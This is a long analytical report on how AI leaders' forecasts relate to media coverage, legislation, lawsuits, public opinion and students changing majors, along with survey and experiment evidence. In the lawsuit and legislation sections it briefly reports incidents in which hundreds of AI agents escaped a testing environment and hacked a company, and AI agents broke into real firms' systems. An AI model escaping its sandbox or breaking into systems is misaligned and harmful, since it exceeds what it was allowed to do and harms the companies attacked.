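Amodei's prediction plainly contributed to the news coverage. Two days after the first article appeared, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were listening, and warned that they might cut jobs too early and regret it. But the first article is evidence that they were considering such cuts before they could have heard him. Axios had already talked to scores of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out when AI could displace staff. Microsoft's 6,000 layoffs, Walmart's 1,500 job cuts and Axios's own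 rule that managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they can fill it also came before the article. Amodei may have sped up some employers' plans, but nobody has shown that he did.

Coverage also drops the dates and conditions attached to predictions. In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reported an interview Amodei gave a year earlier, so a reader who saw only the headline would count the five years from the wrong date. In October Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to one internal model. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that this is the most extreme of three scenarios, not a prediction. The modest scenario gives $34.1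 trillion, only 1.6% more than the model projects without AI.

### Congress and the proposed ban

Some politicians have used the job figures almost unchanged. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI, and Hawley said that experts projected unemployment of 10–20% within five years. The numbers match those in Amodei's Axios interview, but Hawley attributed them to "experts" rather than to the head of an AI company. The forecast was at least used to support the bill, and it may also have helped prompt it, because Amodei had been asking for AI's effect on jobs to be measured.

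Amodei gives his own safety warnings little credit for changing politicians' minds. He writes that most policymakers were hard to persuade while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology, and that the evidence became undeniable only in the months before June 2026. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. His account is fairly credible because he has issued warnings for years and would have every reason to claim that they worked.

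Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. Forecasts in general are a cause of the bill, since nobody has built superintelligence yet. It is much less clear whether company leaders' forecasts are a cause. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer before the bill was introduced. The leaders' statements mostly help the bill's sponsors answer the charge that superintelligence is science fiction.

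### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies are breaking the state's public policy on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers.

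The plaintiffs use predictions of catastrophe and do not appear to use the job forecasts. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, gives two examples of leaders' warnings: Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Musk's remark to Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". The complaint also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry combined might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic submitted the filing on November 10, two days before the suit, when the plaintiffs had presumably written most of their case.

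These quotations are useful supporting evidence, because a company will find it hard to dismiss a danger as speculative when its own chief executive has put the odds at 25%. But Musk's remark had been available for three years without prompting such a suit. The incidents were more recent. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* argued that the break-in had discredited voluntary safety promises. When the companies published a warning of their own, Public Citizen accused them of fighting regulation and then crying for help.

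The lawsuits that have progressed further rely less on predictions. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. After this filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

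In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an earlier plaintiff quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. Pichai was praising the technology, and the article's argument for caution would be just as strong without the quotation.

### What the public believes

If the leaders were persuading people, public expectations should be moving towards those of people inside the companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff answered an internal poll in August, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed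 10,980 adults that month.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about current AI, with about a quarter of each saying it could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Staff expected faster progress. Nine in ten thought AI would do such research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19–40% of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, a view shared by at most 2% of staff.

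Most Americans don't share the leaders' timelines, but 39% is still a lot of people for such an ambitious claim. The survey can't show how many of them got the idea from a company leader. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. Experience may persuade people, or enthusiasts may be quicker to start using AI. In a repeat survey in September, the Nobel figure rose from 39% to 44%. The samples were too large for sampling error alone to explain the rise, but many things besides leaders' speeches happened in those weeks.

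The public was worried about jobs before Amodei spoke to Axios. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an April 2025 poll, found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, though workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. By March 2026, seven in ten thought AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei's warning may be part of the reason, along with layoffs, better chatbots and other people's forecasts. But workers still expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, more than half of Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. AI company leaders seem to have persuaded the fewest people that their own jobs are at risk, and that is the belief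 workers act on when they decide whether to retrain.

AI company leaders have had even less success with warnings of catastrophe. In a late 2025 Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, reported by The Decoder, 64% feared AI would cost people jobs. Only 27% feared AI would go rogue, the least common worry on the list, though leaders had been talking about the end of civilisation for more than two years. Just 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions. The survey came before the break-ins of summer 2026, so the figure for rogue AI may well be higher now.

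### Whether the predictions are sales talk

Critics argue that AI company leaders make alarming forecasts because they attract investors. A chief executive who says that AI will soon do most office work is also implying that his company will soon collect much of what employers now spend on wages. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* points to the filing for Anthropic's stock-market flotation, which implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers. Such forecasts may also help with recruitment, since people who believe that a company is building the most important technology in history will want to work there.

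Amodei told Axios that critics accused him of "just hyping it up", and replied that they should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. His stronger answer is that salesmen don't usually tell the public their product might ruin them, and that he supports policies that would burden companies like his own. In 2025 he proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, and he now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He also rejects the view of some people in the industry that AI just needs better marketing.

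This reply is weaker than it looks, because regulation can help a company that is already large. According to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*, critics close to the Trump administration accuse Anthropic of using alarmism to justify strict rules that would strengthen its market position. A tax or testing requirement that applies to every rival also costs a company less than one it bears alone. And support for regulation in an essay may not carry over to the drafting of a bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi recounts a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and acknowledged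 that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

Many AI company staff seem to believe their leaders' predictions. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, who wrote in September that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Such statements seem unlikely to reassure anyone, including investors. People with nothing to sell, such as those at the AI Futures Project, have made similar forecasts. But sincere beliefs can still be biased. Companies that constantly talk about superintelligence hire people who already expect it, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep expecting it.

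The other defence is that insiders see models before the public does. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, says that Anthropic staff often try unreleased models and have larger budgets for AI tools. That should help them predict the next few months, but nobody has seen the models of 2030. TecnoAndroid adds that if access explained the gap, staff should also have rated today's AI higher than the public did, and they mostly didn't. Insiders could still reply that they have a better view of how fast AI is improving.

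Access to models helps even less in predicting what will happen to jobs. McCrory works at the same company as Amodei and expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by mid-2027. Most of the staff surveyed a few weeks later expected unemployment above 12% in 2030. They could all be looking at the same software and disagreeing about how fast employers will adopt it, which is mostly a question of economics. Gans made the same point in objecting to Hinton.

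The best evidence of whether AI company leaders believe their public predictions would be their companies' private forecasts. If the San Francisco case reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, the plaintiffs could compare internal plans with public statements. Plans that assumed ordinary growth and 5% unemployment while the chief executive was warning of 20% would be strong evidence of insincerity. Anthropic's disclosures so far fit its forecasts fairly well. It says that the share of junior technical staff among its hires has fallen sharply as AI agents take on more work, though 95% of responding staff still expect total headcount to grow within a year. Checking whether leaders make bolder predictions just before raising money would be less useful. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting the newly released Claude 4, but AI companies launch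 products and raise money so often that almost any date would look suspicious.

Forecasts with short deadlines are an easier way to test whether insiders know more than outsiders. Before the next models come out, company staff and independent forecasters could each predict what the models will do, then compare their errors. If the staff were more accurate about the next six months, that would support the claim about access. If their predictions were repeatedly too early, and by more than the independent forecasters', that would support the critics. The question about AI running its own scientific studies by 2027 is already a rough version of this test, because nine in ten staff expected it and only 38% of the public did.

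## College students changing majors because of AI

Workers mostly expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own, but students worry about their own prospects. About 70% of American college students in a 2025 Harvard poll saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, according to the Los Angeles Times article *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors*. Students can also act on the worry more easily than workers can, because they lose little by changing majors early in a degree. In three surveys between October 2025 and May 2026, 10–16% of students said they had already changed field because of AI. College records confirm a large move away from computing but don't show why students left, and a poor job market for graduates explains the move at least as well as AI forecasts do.

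### What students told Gallup

In October 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,801 American students for the Lumina Foundation, which promotes education after high school. Of these, 1,433 were studying for two-year associate degrees and 2,368 for bachelor's degrees. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reported that 14% had thought "a great deal" about changing their field because of AI's possible effect on jobs, and 33% had thought about it "a fair amount". Most headlines gave the combined figure of 47%. In answer to another question, 16% said they had already changed.

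Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* breaks down the answers by type of degree. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* also lists the fields in which students worried least.

| Group | Had thought about changing at least a fair amount | Had changed |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
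| Associate degree | 56% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| Vocational programmes | 71% | 26% |
| Technology | 70% | 25% |
| Business | 54% | – |
| Humanities | 54% | – |
| Engineering | 52% | – |
| Health care | 34% | – |
| Natural sciences | 34% | – |

Differences in field of study probably explain part of the gap between men and women, because many more men study computing and many more women study nursing. Gallup drew its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys online, so they may differ from other students in how much they use technology or worry about it.

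Students often change majors, with or without AI. Of the nearly 1.4 million people who started college in 2017 and had finished a degree by the summer of 2024, 47% had changed their major along the way (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2025). The match with Gallup's 47% is a coincidence. Gallup's students were only partway through their degrees, so fewer of them would normally have switched yet. If a quarter of them had switched, AI would account for nearly two-thirds of the switching.

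That seems too high, and Gallup itself concluded that AI is not yet the main influence on students' choices. Gallup's question named AI as the reason, a format that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. Still, AI may have made switching more common than among the 2017 entrants.

### Why other surveys give different numbers

EAB's *The New Path to Enrollment* (2026) reports that about 10% of the college students it surveyed had changed their intended major because of AI. EAB, a company that sells recruitment services to colleges, surveyed 9,516 people in February and March 2026 who had been due to start college in autumn 2025. The 8,494 who had enrolled answered the questions about AI. Of these students, 42% expected AI to influence the job or career they pursued, 35% did not, and 23% were unsure.

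Two other 42% figures measure different things. Gallup found that 42% of bachelor's students had thought about changing their major. In a survey of more than 5,000 high school students that EAB (2026) published in February, 42% reported changing their intended major because of AI. EAB thinks this figure is so much higher than the 10% in its first-year survey because the first-year survey counts only changes made after enrolling, while the high school survey includes changes that students considered at any point in their college search.

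A SurveyMonkey (2026) poll, run with the television channel CNBC in August, found that 39% of people in school had considered changing their field of study or coursework because of AI. Dropping one programming class would count under that wording. SurveyMonkey's May poll also found 39%, with 10% having already switched fields and 29% considering it. Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* reports a survey by the company Superhuman in which 22% of students had changed their major or concentration, but Superhuman asked about worries over the job market in general.

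| Survey | Who answered | Said they had changed | Wider measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 2025 | Associate and bachelor's students | 16% | 47% had thought about it at least a fair amount |
| EAB, early 2026 | First-year students | About 10% | 42% expected AI to influence their career |
| SurveyMonkey, May 2026 | Students | 10% | 39% had switched or were considering it |
| SurveyMonkey, August 2026 | People in school | Not given separately | 39% had considered changing field or coursework |
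| Superhuman | College students | 22%, over job market worries | – |

Most of the difference between EAB's 10% and Gallup's 16% comes from who answered. EAB surveyed first-year students who had been at college for about six months, whereas some of Gallup's students had had several years to change majors. Gallup also included associate students, who switched more often. Among bachelor's students alone, its figure was 13%, close to EAB's. A reasonable summary is that about one American student in eight says AI has already changed what they study.

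Question wording can change these numbers a great deal. In May, 62% of students surveyed by SurveyMonkey thought AI had made college less worthwhile. By August, only 33% of students thought so, and 30% thought AI had made college more worthwhile. Students are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in three months, so the difference more likely comes from different answer options or a different mix of respondents. A 39% figure that stays the same between surveys calls for the same caution.

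### Students who join technology programmes because of AI

In a Gallup survey, 25% of technology students said they had changed major because of AI. Gallup counted students under the programme they were in when they answered, so these students had moved into technology from another field or switched between technology programmes. Students who had left technology for nursing were counted under health care.

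*A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26% of the students who switched went to social sciences, 17% to business and 13% to technology. Roughly 608 of the 3,801 students had switched, so about 79 moved to technology. Technology lost students overall only if more than about 79 of the 608 started there. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, told reporters that students were moving in both directions, some because they saw opportunity in AI and others because they feared disruption.

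EAB's survey suggests that technology majors lost more students than they gained. EAB asked students what about AI had made them reconsider their major, and 39% of the 670 written answers mentioned technology, 23% creative subjects and 14% business. If about 39% of the students in Gallup's survey who switched majors had started in technology, the field lost about three students for each one it gained. This estimate is rough because some of the students who mentioned technology were moving towards it. Pam Royall, a co-author of the EAB survey, said in an interview republished by WTOP that some students were choosing data science or engineering because of AI while others avoided technology, business and creative work.

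Many young people think of the trades as safe from AI, and Zhang and Johnson write in *AI has students rethinking their majors* that more students have been enrolling in welding, construction and mechanical courses in recent years. Yet vocational students were the most likely of any group to be thinking about leaving. "Vocational" covers very different jobs, so a bookkeeping student may be trying to leave for the same reason that a former programmer is taking up welding. Knowing that 26% of vocational students have switched doesn't tell us whether enrolment rose, fell or stayed level.

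In Gallup's survey, 12% of students said concern about AI's effect on the job market was an important reason they enrolled in college. The survey covered only current students, so it doesn't measure how many people decided against college because of the same concern.

### Enrolment records through autumn 2026

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects enrolment records from American colleges, so its figures show what students did rather than what they told pollsters. The table compares the number of students in computer and information science with the number in the same term a year earlier. The autumn 2025 figures come from the Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), the spring figures from its *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026), and the latest from its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

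| Term | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | −8.1% | – | −14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | −8.4% | −11.2% | – |
| Autumn 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |

The number of undergraduates in computing at four-year colleges first fell from about 659,000 to about 606,000. If the preliminary rate for the second decline holds, about 531,000 remain. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) gives a similar two-year loss of 18.4% for undergraduates.

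A 12% fall in total enrolment in one year implies a larger fall among newer students, because the total includes students who are close to graduating and rarely change major. In a programme with four equal year groups and no early leavers, a 12% fall would require a new first-year group about half the size of the one that just graduated. In practice first-year numbers probably fell by less than that, and some older students switched to other majors. Dropouts account for little of the fall. Among computing students who started in 2024, 85% were back in college the next autumn, the lowest share of the ten largest fields, but only 1.3 percentage points lower than for those who started in 2022.

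Enrolment has shifted in the direction the surveys suggest, but by much less. If 16% of all American associate and bachelor's students had changed major because of AI, more than two million people would have switched. Four-year computing programmes have lost about 125,000 undergraduates, and much of that fall comes from fewer students starting. So most of the switching that students report must be offset by switches in the opposite direction, take place within a broad field, or be switching that would have happened without AI.

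Enrolment is falling in computing but not in technical subjects generally. Undergraduate engineering and health programmes each grew by more than 6% in autumn 2026, while the visual and performing arts shrank by over 4%, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). Data science and data analytics, which the federal classification of subjects has listed only since 2020, had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025. Some of them would once have counted as computer science students. But those programmes took about five years to reach that size, so reclassification can't account for most of computing's loss of 53,000 undergraduates and about 31,000 graduate students in one year.

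These autumn figures come from 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, which will publish final figures in January 2027. They also give little information about foreign students, who fill a large share of American graduate places in computing. Rembert reports that new foreign enrolment fell by 17% in autumn 2025 under the Trump administration's immigration policies. This could matter more than AI for graduate programmes. The graduate figures are also not fully consistent. Rembert gives a two-year fall of 27.1%, but the annual falls of 14.0% and 10.4% compound to about 23%.

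There is less evidence on vocational courses. Fernando (2026), in *What Changing College Enrollment Trends Reveal About the Future of Work*, cites a Clearinghouse figure that 28.3% more community college students were studying for certificates, which are shorter than degrees, in autumn 2025 than in autumn 2021. That period began during the pandemic, a year before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the whole reason for the increase. Certificates also cover much more than the trades.

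Goldman Sachs economists tried to link enrolment directly to AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*. They used census data to identify the jobs held by recent graduates of more than 180 majors, then scored each major by the risk of AI automating those jobs. Management and quantitative methods, computer science, and statistics and decision sciences had the highest risk. Pharmacy, nursing and education were among the safest. The 2025–26 academic year was the first in which enrolment tended to fall in the riskier majors and rise in the safer ones.

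This is better evidence than a poll, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same occupations. If technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then cut back, computing would have a high risk score and falling enrolment even if no student had considered AI. The growth of data science also fits the theory poorly, since data science is closely related to one of the three riskiest groups of majors.

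### The job market for graduates

Students have good reason to think the job market for computing graduates is poor. Higher Ed Dive, citing Federal Reserve Bank of New York data, reports that unemployment in 2024 was 7% among recent computer science graduates and 7.8% among computer engineering graduates, about three percentage points above the overall rate.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Poets&Quants for Undergrads quotes an estimate of 16% for 2022 to 2025, with stable employment among more experienced workers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, reported with RAISE US in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend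 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million shortfall comes from people whom employers never hired, possibly because of AI. A hiring freeze hits new graduates hardest, and younger students hear about it from friends who have just left college.

The timing of the fall in computing enrolment is consistent with students following the job market. Enrolment was still growing in autumn 2024 and began to shrink a year later, a little over two years after white-collar employment started falling. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, says students have historically taken a few years to follow jobs and pay, because they watch how older students fare and because a choice of major is hard to reverse. American medical students seem to have responded to the job market for radiologists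 with a lag of about two years. Computing also lost students after the dot-com crash of 2000, when nobody was forecasting that AI would take programmers' jobs.

The weak job market and AI overlap as explanations. If AI is the reason that employers stopped hiring junior programmers, students who avoid computing are responding to what AI has already done, and forecasts need not have influenced them. Mei thinks the adjustment may be faster this time because AI is so much in the news, so forecasts may still have some influence.

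Perceptions of the job market don't fully explain why students switch. In SurveyMonkey's May poll, 65% of computer science students rated the market as fair or poor, about the same as social science students (66%) and students overall (67%). Yet social science drew the largest group of Gallup's switchers. One student told EAB they had left computer science for electrical and computer engineering after seeing AI replace entry-level jobs, although computer engineering graduates had a higher unemployment rate than computer science graduates in 2024.

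### Students' own use of AI

Students who see a chatbot complete their coursework know it can do so without relying on forecasts. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 27% of men and 17% of women used AI daily for coursework, and that business, technology and engineering students used it most. Men and technology students were also among the most likely to be reconsidering their majors. But 56% of associate students were reconsidering, compared with 42% of bachelor's students, even though the two groups used AI about equally often. Associate students may be more worried about jobs, or may find it easier to switch in a shorter programme.

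Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 computing students at the University of Toronto for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*. All five first-year undergraduates said that AI could easily do their programming assignments, and two students thought it was already better than a junior developer. Others talked about the shortage of junior jobs, or news that large technology companies were laying off developers and using AI instead. Thirteen of the 25 had lost interest in software engineering or development as a career.

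Few of the students wanted to leave computing. In a questionnaire completed by 28 of them, the statement that they had considered leaving their field, or had left one before, because of AI averaged 3.21 out of 7, indicating slight disagreement. The statement that AI had led them to improve their skills, or made them want to, averaged 4.82. Several were adding AI courses, considering graduate school or taking a second subject such as physics. None of these changes would appear as a change of major in a survey or as a loss in enrolment records. The students volunteered in response to flyers and referrals from friends, and the study included only people still in computing, so it missed those who had already left.

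A Dutch study found even less effect on younger students. For *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues asked high school pupils whether the rise of generative AI had affected their decision about studying computing. Of the 80 who answered, 79% reported no influence, 11% (about nine pupils) a positive one and 10% (eight) a negative one. 27.5% of the pupils had once considered studying computing and no longer did, so most of those who lost interest did so for another reason.

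The sample was only 80 pupils, all of whom had chosen informatics as an elective and so were keener on it than most. They answered in about spring 2025, before American computing enrolment began to fall. The Dutch result is still a useful check on the American surveys, because the researchers asked about influence in both directions and made it easy for pupils to answer that there had been none.

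### The part that forecasts played

Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, the best-known forecast, came too late to have started the decline in computing majors. It appeared at the end of May 2025, when most of that autumn's new students had already chosen a college, although many could still choose or change a major. It may have added to the larger decline in 2026.

Forecasts probably influence students indirectly. A 7% unemployment rate means that 93% of recent computer science graduates in the labour force had jobs. Someone who starts a degree in autumn 2026 will look for work in about 2030, so the 2024 rate is a reason to avoid computing only if she expects it to last or get worse. She has to make her own forecast, perhaps based on how last year's graduates fared, her experience with chatbots and what she has heard about the future of programming. Gallup's question about the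 impact AI *might* have captures all of these influences together, whereas information experiments can isolate the effect of a forecast.

Students who seek expert guidance often find conflicting views. Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, told the Associated Press that some advisers thought data scientists would be safe because they build the AI models, but that she kept seeing gloomy reports about jobs. She was considering switching to studio art, reasoning that if she was going to be unemployed, she might as well do something she loved.

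## Experiments that show people AI forecasts

In a Gallup survey reported by Axios, 16% of students said they had changed major because of AI. They could have been reacting to forecasts, to chatbots or to the job market. Researchers can separate these causes by randomly choosing who sees a forecast. They have run several such experiments with adults, and most found that a forecast or warning about AI changed people's beliefs slightly and their plans hardly at all. The best evidence that information can change careers comes from a Dutch experiment that was not about AI.

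### How random assignment isolates a forecast's effect

Suppose an online survey randomly splits 1,000 accounting students into two equal groups. One group reads a forecast that AI will do most accounting work by 2032, and the other, the control group, reads about something unrelated. Because the assignment is random, about the same share of each group will use chatbots, follow the news or have friends who can't find work. If 12% of the forecast group then say they plan to leave accounting, against 9% of the control group, the best estimate of the forecast's effect is three percentage points. The control group provides the comparison, so no student has to guess what she would have planned without the forecast. The estimate is still uncertain. Even if the forecast had no effect, groups of 500 would differ by three points or more about one time in eight by chance.

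If the control group reads nothing about AI, a difference between the groups could come from the forecast or just from having been prompted to think about AI. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, avoided this problem by comparing people who had read different numbers. In May and June 2024 they collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the United States and Japan. One group read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs. Another read the same sentence with 47%.

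People in both countries revised their own estimates. Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement also became more willing to use generative AI at work. Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker demand for their own jobs in the short term, but were no more interested in using or learning the technology. The forecasts were shown without dates, and the 47% figure comes from a 2017 estimate of the share of jobs that computers in general could automate, made five years before ChatGPT came out. The researchers also wrote "replaced" where their sources had "exposed", because they thought people would interpret "exposed" in different ways, so workers were responding to a somewhat different claim from the one in either source.

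These experiments have some limits that better wording wouldn't fix. Participants have to read the forecast, whereas outside a survey they might scroll past it. They usually answer within minutes, so the results give little evidence of whether the effect lasts. And by now any control group has heard plenty of AI forecasts, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing one more. If years of warnings have already put a student off accounting, reading another won't change her mind, and the researcher will record no effect.

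### Telling people when AI will take jobs

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how people respond to timelines for AI replacing workers. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, split at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group saw no timeline.

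Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income.

According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three groups that read a forecast were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. Bringing the date closer generally didn't raise concern or policy support either. UC Merced's news story, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that people who read about rapid AI development thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook stayed much the same. The story gives two accounts of the effect on worry. One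 is that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The other, which matches the abstract, is that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date.

Menon and Zhang had reason to expect a stronger effect. According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a threat two years away should feel more real than one 36 years away. However, Zhang had already found in three experiments that raising awareness of workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises those experiments.

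People's beliefs about automation can change, at least when the news is good. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans. Most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were worried about their own prospects. Concern fell among a randomly selected group who were shown scientific evidence on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, though the response depended on what people had believed beforehand.

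Of Menon and Zhang's three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, though they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. In March 2024, sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, a reader who thought it absurd that AI would replace nurses by 2026 might well have ignored the rest of the paragraph too. But credibility doesn't explain why people worried most about the date that gave many of them the least reason to fear for their own jobs. A participant who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 in 2060. Participants may have been thinking of their children, or of society in general.

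### What a null result can rule out

The result could also be due to chance, and judging that requires knowing how large an effect the experiment could have detected. An experiment's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Two groups must differ by 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of repeated experiments to reach significance.

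Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations at the 5% significance level (2.8 × √(2/610)). On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is a change from 50% to 58%.

| People in each group | Smallest effect found 80% of the time (standard deviations) | Same effect on an evenly split yes-or-no question |
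|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.75 | 34 points |
| 250 | 0.25 | 12 points |
| 610 | 0.16 | 8 points |
| 1,500 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 2 points |

Even if the people who read 2026 and the people who read 2060 had given the same average answer, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.11 to +0.11 standard deviations. That would rule out a change of more than about six percentage points on an evenly split question, but not a change of four points, which would matter a lot to anyone campaigning for a retraining programme. If a near date raised support from 50% to 55%, an experiment of this size would detect the change only about 40% of the time. So we can be fairly confident that one paragraph with a close date didn't transform people's politics, but much less confident that it had no effect.

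Pooling the three forecast groups, which compares 1,830 people with 610, lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.16 to 0.13 standard deviations. This may be why the increase in concern about unemployment showed up in the pooled comparison.

The same arithmetic suggests that chance explains the 2060 result at least as well as credibility does. If all three forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, each would have had about a 40% chance of reaching significance against the control group, so one significant result in three would be unsurprising. To show that the 2060 forecast raised worry more than the 2026 forecast, researchers would have to compare those two groups directly, and a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would usually be too small to detect.

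A repeat would also be valuable because participants answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, when systems began to do several hours of a software engineer's work unaided. Americans have also become more worried since then. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that fear of losing a job to AI grew between December 2024 and December 2025. By March 2026, the average American worker put the chance of losing their own job to AI within two years at 20%, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). A forecast for the near future might now seem more believable and so have a larger effect, or it might have a smaller one because more people have already absorbed the message.

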